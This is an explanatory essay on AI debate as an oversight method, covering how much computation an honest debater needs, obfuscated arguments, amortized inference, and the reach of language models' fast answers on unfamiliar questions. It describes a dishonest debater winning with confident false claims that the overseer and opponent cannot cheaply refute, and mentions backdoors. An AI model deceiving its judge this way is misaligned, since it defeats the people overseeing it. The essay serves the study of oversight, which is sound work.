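# Novel questions and the limits of learned intuition in AI debate

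## Debate between AI systems and the cost of being honest

AI debate is a proposed way to train and oversee AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The judge is a person, or a model that predicts what a person would decide. If the rules are good, the side defending the correct answer (the honest debater) tends to beat the side defending a wrong one (the dishonest debater), and both systems learn to defend correct answers.

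*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large code change and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, saying that a library call doesn't do what the coder says it does. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production environment runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly check that last point without reading the rest of the change.

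Now suppose that the code does contain a bug, and that the coder, instead of citing documentation, defends it with a claim about how a custom storage engine orders its writes after a power failure. The reviewer saw many disputes about library versions in training, but never a question about an engine like this. A patient reader could find the answer somewhere in twenty thousand lines of source code, but the coder can make the claim in one confident sentence without looking. Does what the reviewer learned in training apply to a question like this? If not, who has to do the work of finding the answer?

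### One path through the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply addresses only the point that the speaker expects to decide the matter, not everything for or against either place. A debater who switches to another answer halfway through, such as Hawaii, loses.

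All the arguments and counterarguments that could bear on a question form a tree, which grows quickly. In the notation of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), if each claim splits into *q* subclaims, down to a depth of *d*, the tree has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> endpoints. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, there are a million endpoints, and a single debate reaches only one of them.

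Irving and colleagues use an analogy to the board game Go to explain why one endpoint of a debate can give the judge evidence about the other 999,999. The best opening move in Go depends on every possible continuation, yet a single game between strong players is decent evidence about who opened well, because a strong player who saw a better continuation would have taken it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that this requires the debaters to anticipate how the argument would go down each branch and choose accordingly. This is demanding, since at every fork the honest debater needs to know which subclaim is false before anybody has examined it. The judge's work is light only because the debater already has this knowledge.

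### What unlimited computation left out

Irving and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a debate about counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below 2<sup>*n*</sup> and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about *n* rounds they disagree over a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For *n* = 100, the judge does a hundred or so small sums and one primality test. But Bob can identify the wrong half only if he knows the true counts, and the fastest method the paper cites for finding them takes on the order of 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps, or about a million billion for *n* = 100.

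The 2018 theory gave both debaters unlimited computation, so it didn't account for Bob's labour. This assumption isolates the judge's role. If the debaters can work out anything, the only remaining question is whether a weak judge's verdicts are enough to get correct answers from them. With perfect play and a judge limited to quick checks, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, roughly the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper calls these results only analogies.

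Nobody seems to have believed the theorem's assumption of unlimited computation literally. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, calls it unrealistic. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the hope that learned intuition would serve the same purpose in practice. The hope was that trained debaters would have internal representations good enough to handle problems that would be exponentially long if written out in human terms, and that a debate would unpack only the few parts the judge needed to see. They came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computation, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify with its own resources.

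*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the theory of debate, allows a rough calculation of how much work debate can save. Suppose that a solution takes *T* steps when the debater may answer certain questions by intuition, at one step each, and that spelling out any one of those answers in steps a person could check takes another *T*. The full human-checkable argument is then about *T*<sup>2</sup> steps long. In a debate, one side writes the short version, the other names a single suspicious step, and only that step is spelled out, for a total of about 2*T*. If *T* is a thousand, debate takes about two thousand steps instead of a million. This saving disappears if the opponent cannot name the step, because an honest debater who can only answer "I don't know" by intuition at each of the thousand steps has to work through them all, which again takes about a million steps.

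The honest debater has more work to do because a false claim takes almost no effort to make. Theorists have mostly assumed that the two debaters have equal ability. Irving has remarked in an online discussion that the field has for years deliberately assumed debaters with similar heuristics and computing power, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists equal ability among the assumptions that may fail in reality. But the work can be unequal even when ability is equal. For example, two copies of one model are equally ignorant of the storage engine, but only the honest copy needs to know how it works.

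Experiments provide little evidence about how hard it is to debate honestly on novel questions, mostly because of how researchers design them. In the only experiment of the 2018 paper, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, which had to name the digit. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. The programs had no trained intuition. They ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, so no image could be unfamiliar to them. Most later experiments show the debaters a text or other reference material and hide it from the judge, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)* criticises as an artificial barrier. An honest debater can then look up its answers in the passage, so these experiments measure the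 judge's performance, and the results vary. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### The terms of the problem

A learned heuristic, or intuition, is the fast answering procedure that training leaves in a model. For example, a reviewer uses one when it sees date-handling code and immediately expects it to fail on 29 February. Amortization produces these heuristics by doing computation once, in training, so that later answers need little. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the heuristic as a black box that returns yes, no or "I don't know" in a single step. This is a generous idealisation, because a real network may return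 a confident wrong answer where the black box would return "I don't know".

Fresh computation means that the debater works out the answer step by step because no heuristic supplies it. For the storage engine, that would mean reading the source, finding the code that runs after a crash, and following the order of writes by hand.

The training distribution, μ, describes how often different questions appear in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use μ for the opening questions of debates. To describe what a debater has had the chance to learn, μ must also cover subquestions, the smaller questions into which debaters break a claim. A system trained on ordinary business software might see date handling in one debate out of fifty and crash recovery in one out of a million. A question is unfamiliar if the heuristic is unreliable on it because training included few or no similar questions. A rare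 question can still be familiar if it resembles common ones closely enough for the same intuition to work.

Many guarantees about debate are averages over μ, the distribution of questions. They require correct answers on almost all questions drawn from μ, so a protocol can meet them even if all its failures are on rare questions. Li and colleagues regard this as a weakness of earlier work and offer a protocol whose guarantee holds for each question separately. The 2018 paper lists distributional shift, a change between the questions in training and those that come later, among the problems that debate does not address.

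A debate protocol should guarantee completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a correct answer can win, so if the code change is correct, the coder must have a way to defeat any objection, however ingenious. Soundness means that a debater defending a wrong answer can be beaten, so if the change has a bug, the reviewer must have a way to defeat any defence. The honest debater is therefore the coder in the first case and the reviewer in the second. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines both conditions in terms of probabilities. The defender of a correct answer must win with a probability of at least *c*, which is above one half, and the defender of a wrong answer must win with a probability of at most *s*, which is below one half.

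Their definition also limits the running time of the honest strategies, but not of the dishonest ones. In the original framework, the honest strategy could need an exponential number of steps. A guarantee that honesty can win is of little use in training if the honest debater can't carry out the computation required. The honest side would lose those debates, and the reward would train both systems to stop being honest in them.

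### Why a subquestion can be hard

A debater can get stuck on a subquestion for quite different reasons, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Some subquestions are infeasible for anyone to solve. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater can still pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which without factoring the number. An obfuscated argument is an argument like this one, which certainly contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano use the example only as a simple illustration and doubt that it would cause problems in a real debate.

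The storage engine is different because its question, though unfamiliar, can be answered with fresh computation, and the only issue is how much. Something like this seems to have happened in the experiments that Barnes and colleagues describe. Beth Barnes was playing both sides of a physics debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. She was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not find the flaw. The physics is old, and somebody with more time or more practice in fluid mechanics could presumably have found it. Her team nonetheless presents the episode as an example of arguments too long or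 confusing for either debater to handle, and debaters probably do find it hard to tell an unfamiliar question from an intractable one during a debate.

A debater may also be able to answer a subquestion but not justify the answer. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are entitled to 90% confidence far more often than they can write down an argument for it that a layperson could check. For example, a reviewer that has seen ten thousand memory bugs may be right that a function contains another one, but have no chain of small steps to show the judge. Buhl and colleagues likewise worry that some truths are knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. In such cases, the debater's intuition is good enough to answer the question, but the debate still cannot use it.

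The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Practice on storage engines should let a debater handle the next question about crash recovery with little computation. As far as anyone knows, practice at factoring would not help in the same way. If a debater is right for reasons it cannot convey, more practice would improve its intuition but would not give it the argument it lacks. Unfamiliar but solvable questions are the ones where the reach of learned intuition determines whether a debate takes little computation or a lot. The line between these questions and infeasible ones depends on the computation budget. If reading the engine's source takes a thousand times the computation that the reviewer has for the debate, the question might as well be unsolvable.

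Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, because a debate in which anyone may plead ignorance about anything is useless. This condition is easiest to meet when nobody could know the answer. It is harder to meet in the storage engine case, where the reviewer who says "I don't know" is telling the truth, but the coder can truthfully reply that the source code is available to read.

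## How training turns repeated reasoning into fast answers

Much of the theory of amortization comes from cognitive scientists trying to explain how people make quick, fairly sensible probability judgements when exact calculation would take far too long.

### Reusing an earlier answer

Standard methods of calculating with probabilities are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much work as answering two different ones. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, think that human reasoning is unlikely to work like this. Their example is a picture in which most people at first struggle to make out anything. Once people have found the dalmatian in it, they recognise it instantly every time.

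Exact repeats are rare, though, so it is more useful to be able to reuse an old answer on a new but related question. Gershman and Goodman call this amortized inference, and they illustrate it with an enemy trying to bribe the officers in a chain of command. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior has defected and 0.3 if not.

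Suppose that two subordinates of the same middle-ranking officer have both defected. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he has defected too is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. Now suppose that a second middle-ranking officer is known to have defected, and we want to know whether the general has. The first question is part of this one, so someone who remembers the 84% can finish in two short steps instead of considering every combination of loyalty and defection that fits the facts. The first officer's likely defection puts the probability that the general has defected at about 64% (0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3), and the second officer's defection raises it to about 80%.

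To find out whether people do this, Gershman and Goodman gave 146 participants six questions about the officers. Half answered the smaller question before the larger one, and half answered it after. The researchers used each person's answer to the smaller question, right or wrong, to calculate what that person would answer to the larger question if they reused it. These predictions correlated with the real answers when the smaller question came first (*r* = 0.28) but not when it came second (*r* = −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero). A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation, so reuse was at most a modest part of how people answered. In a second experiment, participants answered the larger question faster, relative to a similar question with no reusable part, if they had already answered the smaller one.

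Dasgupta (2019) distinguishes potential knowledge from realized knowledge in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*. Anyone who knows the rules of mathematics has potential knowledge of every theorem that follows from them, but has realized only the few whose proofs they have worked out. Similarly, a reviewer with access to a storage engine's source code has potential knowledge of how the engine orders its writes after a crash. Turning that knowledge into an answer takes computation, and amortization reduces the amount needed only if earlier computation overlaps with what the new question requires. Dasgupta adds that the distinction is less clear in most machine learning, where a network learns facts about the world and ways of reasoning about them at the same time.

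### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training a heuristic costs *C*, that each fast answer then costs *c*, and that working out an answer explicitly costs *T*. Over *N* questions, amortization saves computation if

*C* + *Nc* < *NT*, or equivalently *N* > *C*/(*T* − *c*).

If an explicit answer takes 1,000 units of computation, a fast answer from a learned heuristic takes 1, and training the heuristic takes 10 million, then the heuristic saves computation overall after about ten thousand questions. After a million questions, the total is 11 million units, including training, instead of a billion.

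The same calculation gives a different result for a rare topic. Suppose that a reviewer will handle ten million questions over its lifetime, of which one in fifty (200,000) are about date handling and one in a million (ten) are about crash recovery in unusual storage engines. If learning either topic takes 10 million units of computation, the date-handling heuristic saves about 200 million units, but the crash-recovery heuristic saves only about 10,000, a thousandth of what it took to learn. Somebody who wanted only to minimise computation would leave crash recovery unlearned. Dasgupta makes the same point about people. When a query is rare, there may be too little past experience to reuse, and storing and retrieving old answers may take more effort than it saves. Gershman and Goodman likewise expect a good memory to favour frequent inferences over rare ones.

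This sum is only approximate, for two reasons. First, topics overlap. A reviewer that has learned how ordinary databases write to disk already knows part of what it needs to know about the storage engine, so the remaining *C* may be much smaller than 10 million. Second, a fast answer can be a first guess for a slower calculation, which Dasgupta expects to need fewer steps when the guess is good. A half-familiar question may therefore take any amount of computation between *c* and *T*.

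The other reason is that the inequality includes only computation and leaves out whether the fast answer is as accurate as the slow one. In a debate, one wrong answer at a fork can lose the whole argument. A heuristic that saves a lot of computation on average may therefore still leave the honest debater worse off, depending on which questions it gets wrong.

### Where limited capacity goes

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, offer an account of which questions those will be. They propose that people have a recognition model, a learned function that takes a query and returns a probability for each possible answer, without working through the calculation. Training chooses the model's parameters φ to minimise

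E<sub>*q*∼μ</sub> [ *D*( *Q*<sub>φ</sub>(·|*q*) ‖ *P*(·|*q*) ) ].

Here *q* is a query, *P* is the correct distribution over answers, and *Q*<sub>φ</sub> is the distribution the model returns. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. E<sub>*q*∼μ</sub> means an average over queries, weighted by how often each occurs. Training minimizes only this average, so it does not guarantee a good answer to any particular query.

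A real model uses the same parameters for every query, so an adjustment that improves one answer can make another worse. A model with unlimited capacity would avoid this problem because it could fit each query separately. The resulting loss of accuracy, compared with a separate calculation for each case, is usually called the *amortisation gap*. *Hybrid predictive coding*, a paper on models of the brain, describes this gap as the drawback of getting an answer in a single pass through a network.

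Dasgupta trained very small neural networks to judge which of two urns some coloured balls had come from. A network with eight hidden units (the internal units between input and output) learned to give almost exactly the right probabilities. A network with only two gave nearly the same answer for all true odds more extreme than about 150 to 1. Dasgupta then retrained the small network on a different mix of queries, in which the rule for combining evidence was the same but 90% of the draws contained almost no evidence for either urn. Its estimates became much less extreme, rarely giving either urn a probability above about 73%, however strong the evidence in the test.

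In another simulation, a network learned to ignore important information, the starting odds, because they were the same in every training query. It still ignored them when they changed in the test. Similarly, a reviewer trained only on code for one operating system would have no reason to learn that the operating system matters.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the theory on 201 people, recruited online, by manipulating the query distribution. On each trial, a wheel of fortune picked one of two urns, and a ball was drawn from that urn. Participants saw the wheel, the mixture of balls in each urn, and the colour of the drawn ball, then judged which urn it came from. A correct judgement combines the odds on the wheel with the evidence from the ball.

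One group completed eight blocks of ten trials with an informative wheel and uninformative balls. The wheel favoured one urn with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, while the proportion of balls in the main colour was only 0.5 or 0.6. For the other group, the balls were informative and the wheel was uninformative. Both groups then completed the same two test blocks. The screen showed all the information needed for a correct answer on every trial, so earlier trials could not teach participants any facts they lacked.

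The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to each source in the test, where a weight of 1 is correct and a lower weight means that people reacted too little. Participants who had trained with informative wheels gave the wheel a weight of 0.88 and the ball 0.70. Those who had trained with informative balls gave the wheel 0.78 and the ball 0.92. If the wheel favours the left urn by 80% to 20% and the ball favours the right urn just as strongly, the correct probability for the left urn is 50%. The estimated weights imply that the first group would put it at about 56% and the second group at about 45%.

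The network simulations had predicted a much stronger version of this pattern. After training with informative wheels, simulated participants gave the wheel a weight of 0.80 and the ball 0.21. After training with informative balls, they gave the wheel 0.29 and the ball 0.71. People may have shifted less than the networks because they could also reason about each trial afresh. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the mix of past questions influences fast judgement than it is for any particular account of the mechanism.

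### Old mistakes in new answers

When people reuse an earlier answer, they also repeat its errors. Dasgupta and colleagues used this to detect reuse in three experiments, first published in 2018. In the first, 84 participants imagined that a friend was looking at a photograph and had mentioned one object in it, such as a table. They estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the photograph also showed something beginning with C. The average estimate was 50 when the question gave no examples, 59 when the examples were a chair, a computer and a curtain, and 31 when they were a cannon, a cow and a canoe, although all three versions asked for the same probability.

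The next question was about objects beginning with C or R and included no examples. Participants who had just read about cannons and cows gave an average answer of 46, compared with 57 for those who had seen the plain version. The misleading examples had distorted their first answers, and part of that distortion carried over into the second. The chair and computer examples had a weaker effect, and participants who had read them averaged 58.

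The second experiment, with 80 participants, tested a simpler explanation, that people who have just given a low number tend to give another. Some of the second questions shared no letter with the first, such as T or R after C. In those cases, errors in the two answers were much less closely related, with a correlation of 0.15 instead of 0.41. Participants seem to have reused an answer mainly when it was part of the new one.

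In the third experiment, the object in the photograph changed between the two questions. After a question about a scene with a chair, some participants were asked about a scene with a book, which tends to contain similar things, and others about a scene with a road. Inflated estimates carried over to the similar scenes, but there was no reliable sign that they carried over to the dissimilar ones. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), so this is only weak evidence that people know when reuse is appropriate.

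It isn't obvious how a reasoner could tell which scenes are similar. The researchers chose similar and dissimilar scenes by comparing the correct probabilities for each, and Dasgupta points out that a reasoner cannot do this without already having the answers it is trying to avoid computing. A trained network does not need to compare them, because it uses the same parameters for all queries, and what it learned from one automatically affects its answers to others. But this happens whether or not the old answer is a good guide to the new one. For example, two storage engines with similar documentation may order their writes in opposite ways, and a reviewer that has studied one may answer confidently and wrongly about the other.

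### What average accuracy leaves open

Suppose that a heuristic is wrong on 0.1% of the questions in training. Like the debate guarantees that average over μ, this allows complete failure on a rare topic. Divide the questions into types, and let μ<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of type *i* in training and *e*<sub>*i*</sub> the error rate on it. The average error is then

ε = μ<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + μ<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + …

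No term on the right is negative, so *e*<sub>*i*</sub> can be at most ε/μ<sub>*i*</sub>. For a type that makes up 5% of training, an average error of 0.1% limits the error rate on that type to 2%. For a type that makes up 0.05%, the formula gives 200%, so it sets no limit. The heuristic could get every question of that type wrong and use only half of the permitted average error.

Training does little to prevent this. If the reviewer always gets crash recovery wrong, correcting this completely would lower its average error by only one in a million. Date handling is twenty thousand times as common, so lowering its error rate by a hundredth of a percentage point would help twice as much. Dasgupta shows the same effect by rewriting the recognition model's objective for a single query. All the other queries then pull on the answer with a strength roughly proportional to 1/μ(*q*). As the query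 gets rarer, the pull gets stronger, until the answer depends entirely on what suits the other queries.

In one of Dasgupta's simulations, networks learned to judge probabilities from queries whose correct answers tended to be high. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.78 with the correct answers on new queries with the same spread of answers, but only 0.14 on queries whose correct answers tended to be low. The rules of probability were the same in both tests, and half of the second set came from a part of the distribution that the two sets had in common. These networks were tiny, so the figures are little guide to how much worse a large model would do on unfamiliar queries, but they show that a heuristic can look reliable in one test and nearly useless in another that differs only in the mix of questions.

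A guarantee does survive if the mix changes only moderately. Let *e*(*q*) be the probability that the heuristic is wrong on question *q*, and suppose that later questions come from a new distribution ν in which no question is more than *K* times as likely as it was in training, so that ν(*q*) ≤ *K*μ(*q*) for every *q*. Then

new error = Σ ν(*q*)*e*(*q*) ≤ Σ *K*μ(*q*)*e*(*q*) = *K*ε.

If no question becomes more than ten times as common as it was in training (*K* = 10), a heuristic with a training error of 0.1% will have an error of at most 1%. If *K* is a thousand, the bound is 100% and rules nothing out. The error reaches the bound when all of the heuristic's mistakes are on questions that became *K* times as common. This is unlikely if the mix of questions drifts at random, but much more likely if someone who benefits from the mistakes chooses the questions.

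The bound gives no guarantee for a question that was absent from training. For such a question μ(*q*) is zero, so no finite *K* makes *K*μ(*q*) as large as the probability the question now has. The training error contains no information about the question either, because the average over μ is the same whether the heuristic gets it right or wrong.

This is a serious limitation because long questions almost never repeat exactly. No two large code changes are identical, so *K* is almost always infinite if *q* is a complete question about a particular piece of code. Getting a finite *K* requires grouping questions into types and comparing how common each type is. But the bound then holds only if the error rate within each type stays the same, and it might not. For example, a shift from simple date-handling bugs to obscure ones would leave the share of date-handling questions unchanged but could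 greatly raise the error rate.

A heuristic can still work on new questions. Trained systems often do well on questions they have never seen, as image classifiers do on new photographs. But average accuracy in training does not guarantee this, so any confidence has to come from experiments, such as those on language models, or from known structure in the questions themselves.

### Turning a strange question into typical ones

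For some problems, known structure is enough. In *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1993), Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to use a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on every input, with high probability. Richard Lipton developed the same idea around the same time. The method relies on random self-reduction, answering a question by asking the same kind of question about randomly chosen inputs.

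The simplest case is a linear function modulo a prime *p*, which satisfies *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*), with all sums taken modulo *p*. It follows that for any *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

To find *f*(*x*), we pick *r* at random, run the program on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtract the second result from the first. Suppose *f*(*x*) = 7*x* modulo 101, and a learned heuristic gives the right value for every number from 0 to 100 except 13. Using it to compute *f*(13) directly always fails. If *r* is 40, the heuristic instead computes *f*(53), which is 68, and *f*(40), which is 78. The difference is −10, or 91 modulo 101, which is the correct value of *f*(13).

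The method works because *r* is equally likely to be any number, and so is *x* + *r*, whatever *x* is. Each of the two replacement questions is therefore typical, even if the original question is unusual. If the heuristic is wrong on 1% of inputs, it has a 1% chance of getting each replacement wrong, and the chance that it gets at least one wrong is at most 2%. The answer is therefore right at least 98% of the time for every input. In the example, the heuristic gets a replacement wrong for only two of the 101 possible values of *r*, 0 and 13.

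Repetition improves this further. Suppose the debater runs the procedure three times with independent choices of *r* and takes the majority answer. This can fail only if at least two of the three runs are wrong, which has probability at most 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. It requires six fast answers instead of one. For a debater with an accurate enough heuristic, this would solve the problem of unfamiliar questions with very little extra computation.

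The procedure works even when no one knows where the faults are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) illustrates this with a program for modular addition that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A wrapper program disguises each sum by adding a random number to one term and subtracting it from the other. It repeats this with many random numbers and takes a majority vote, which can make the error rate as small as desired. The paper then examines whether something similar could protect machine learning models from backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker can trigger with particular inputs.

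Correction requires the program to be right on most inputs, so Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld pair each corrector with a tester that checks this first. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that both can run efficiently and be made reliable to any chosen level of confidence. The quality of the correction depends on how accurate the program was at the start. For functions on strings of bits, *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states the general result that a program that differs from a linear function on a small fraction ε of inputs yields a procedure whose error on every input is at most a constant times ε.

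### The structure this needs

*A Note on the Hardness of Problems from Cryptographic Group Actions* (2022) defines random self-reduction using two efficient procedures. The first uses random bits to turn the original question into *k* new questions, and the second recovers the answer to the original question from the answers to the new ones. In the linear example, *k* is two, the first procedure is addition, and the second is subtraction.

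This can rescue a learned heuristic only if three conditions hold. Somebody must know an exact rule that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Each new question must look like a random draw from a distribution on which the heuristic is accurate, however odd the original question was. And combining the answers must take much less computation than solving the original question directly. If a heuristic for the linear function had trained only on numbers below ten, it would fail the second condition, because *r* and *x* + *r* can be any numbers up to *p* − 1, and most of them would be unfamiliar.

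Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that the trick extends to many hard problems. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Many questions about code have this form, such as whether some short input makes a function return a wrong value, where the input itself is the proof. A self-corrector turns any algorithm that is right on most inputs into one of similar efficiency that is right on all of them. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) prove in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* that if an NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive self-corrector, one that fixes all of its questions before seeing any answers, then the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. This hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly general classes of problems that starts with NP, and hardly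 any complexity theorists expect it to collapse. Feigenbaum and Fortnow had reached the same conclusion in 1993 for the narrower case of random self-reductions.

*Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of the field, lists two approaches that the theorem does not rule out. A self-corrector might be adaptive, choosing later questions based on earlier answers, or it might examine the algorithm's code instead of treating it as a black box. Nobody has shown that either works for an NP-complete problem.

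Some harder problems do have random self-reductions. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) notes that they exist for certain PSPACE-complete problems, and PSPACE is the class that debate covers in the idealised theory of Irving and colleagues. But this is little comfort, because the reduction can only correct the rare mistakes of a heuristic that is already right on most random instances. If every instance of a problem reduces to random ones, then the random ones are, taken together, as hard as the worst. A fast heuristic that was right on most of them would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and almost nobody believes that there is one.

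Random self-reduction first became important in cryptography because it rules out a large set of easy instances when the problem as a whole is hard. According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Goldwasser and Micali defined it in 1984 to show that certain encryption schemes were hard to break on average if the underlying problem was hard in the worst case. The same property means that a debater cannot start answering most questions by intuition unless the whole problem is easy.

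For ordinary questions, nobody knows how to combine the question about the storage engine with a random software question to get another typical software question, and then recover the original answer from the answer to the new one. A small change to a question about code can change the answer in ways that nobody can predict without working it out. *Learning Randomized Reductions* describes a method that searches for reductions automatically by evaluating programs at random points, fitting equations to the results and checking the equations formally. Its benchmark consists of 80 scientific and machine learning functions that a program can evaluate at any number of random points, whereas a reviewer has one engine and one disputed claim about it.

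Debate superficially resembles random self-reduction because both answer a question by breaking it into subquestions. But the subquestions in a debate come from the content of the disagreement. A dispute about crash recovery usually leads to smaller questions about crash recovery, which may be easier than the original without being more familiar.

Asking the same question several times in different words does not have the same effect either. In the linear example, a majority vote helps because each run applies the heuristic to different, randomly chosen inputs, so a mistake in one run does not make a mistake in the next more likely. Three phrasings of the crash-recovery question are all still about crash recovery. If the heuristic is wrong about this engine because training contained nothing like it, it will probably be wrong all three times, and a majority vote will not correct the error.

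## How far language models' fast answers reach beyond familiar questions

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. A model that has to answer at once must therefore find the answer in a single pass through its network, which is about as close as an experiment can get to testing a learned heuristic on its own. If the model can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it can do new computation by reading each step back and building on it, and it can take more steps when the question is harder. Asking the same question both ways shows how much of the answer comes from the heuristic and how much the model has to work out.

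Fast answers and written reasoning aren't entirely separate, because a model also picks each written step quickly, by intuition. A chain of thought is a series of fast answers to smaller questions, and it can go wrong if those questions are unfamiliar too.

### Two facts that never met in training

A reviewer may know that a library changed its behaviour in version 5, and that the production environment runs version 5, without having seen the two facts together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether language models can combine such facts immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts always appeared in separate documents. For 450 sets of names,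 the training data also included the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without intermediate steps, to give the models a chance to learn how to combine facts. They then asked the models the combined question for another 243 sets.

The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on the combined question when they could write out the steps. Without the steps, they did no better than chance. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave the right city about the same probability as a random city from the other answers.

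The order in which a network stores facts may be part of the reason, but not all of it. Information passes through the layers in one direction, so the network can look up Russ's wife and then her birthplace only if the first fact sits in an earlier layer than the second. If that were the only obstacle, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have succeeded on those. The researchers also forced the right order by training different layers on different facts, and the models still failed. They guess that a network learns "Hay" separately as an answer and as a subject, and that the internal form that produces her name can't be used to look up facts about her. Writing the name down avoids this problem because the model then processes it like any other text.

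The models did better when they had learned one of the facts in ordinary pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, among other things, and asked when those languages were released or who created them. The model could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had combined them every time it could recall both, it would have answered roughly 64% of the questions correctly, but it answered only about 20%.

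Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on real facts in *ImplicitHop*. Their questions chain together entries from Wikidata, such as the year the director of *Jaws* was born, and they tested each model only on questions for which it could recall every fact in the chain. With written reasoning switched off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37–64% of the questions that combined two facts, and at most 12% of those that combined four or more. Accuracy fell more steeply than it would if every link had the same chance of failure. In that case, a model that answers 64% of two-fact questions, which have one link, should answer about 26% (0.64³) of four-fact questions, which have three.

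The same models did far better when the prompt stated the facts, using invented names and mixing in 16 decoy chains. They got every two-fact question right and at least 94% of three-fact questions, but the best model got only 29% of six-fact questions right. Debate has an advantage here because the text that both sides read contains every claim either side has made. A reviewer can probably connect two or three of these claims in a fast answer, but it is likely to be much less reliable at connecting them with facts it has to recall from memory.

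Larger models are better at this, but size does not remove the limit. The models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, could not reliably beat guessing on a question that larger models should find easy. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then named three more and said whose birth year each of them shared. The model had to work out the birth year of one of the second three. Detkov and colleagues tested models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters on random networks of 50 to 60 points, listing every connection in the prompt. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. The other twelve models, large and small, showed the same pattern.

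### Longer chains of familiar steps

Written steps help even more with long questions. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to transform strings of symbols using five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. In one experiment, every training example applied three operations in a row, and the test questions applied up to nine.

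| Operations in the question | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written steps | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
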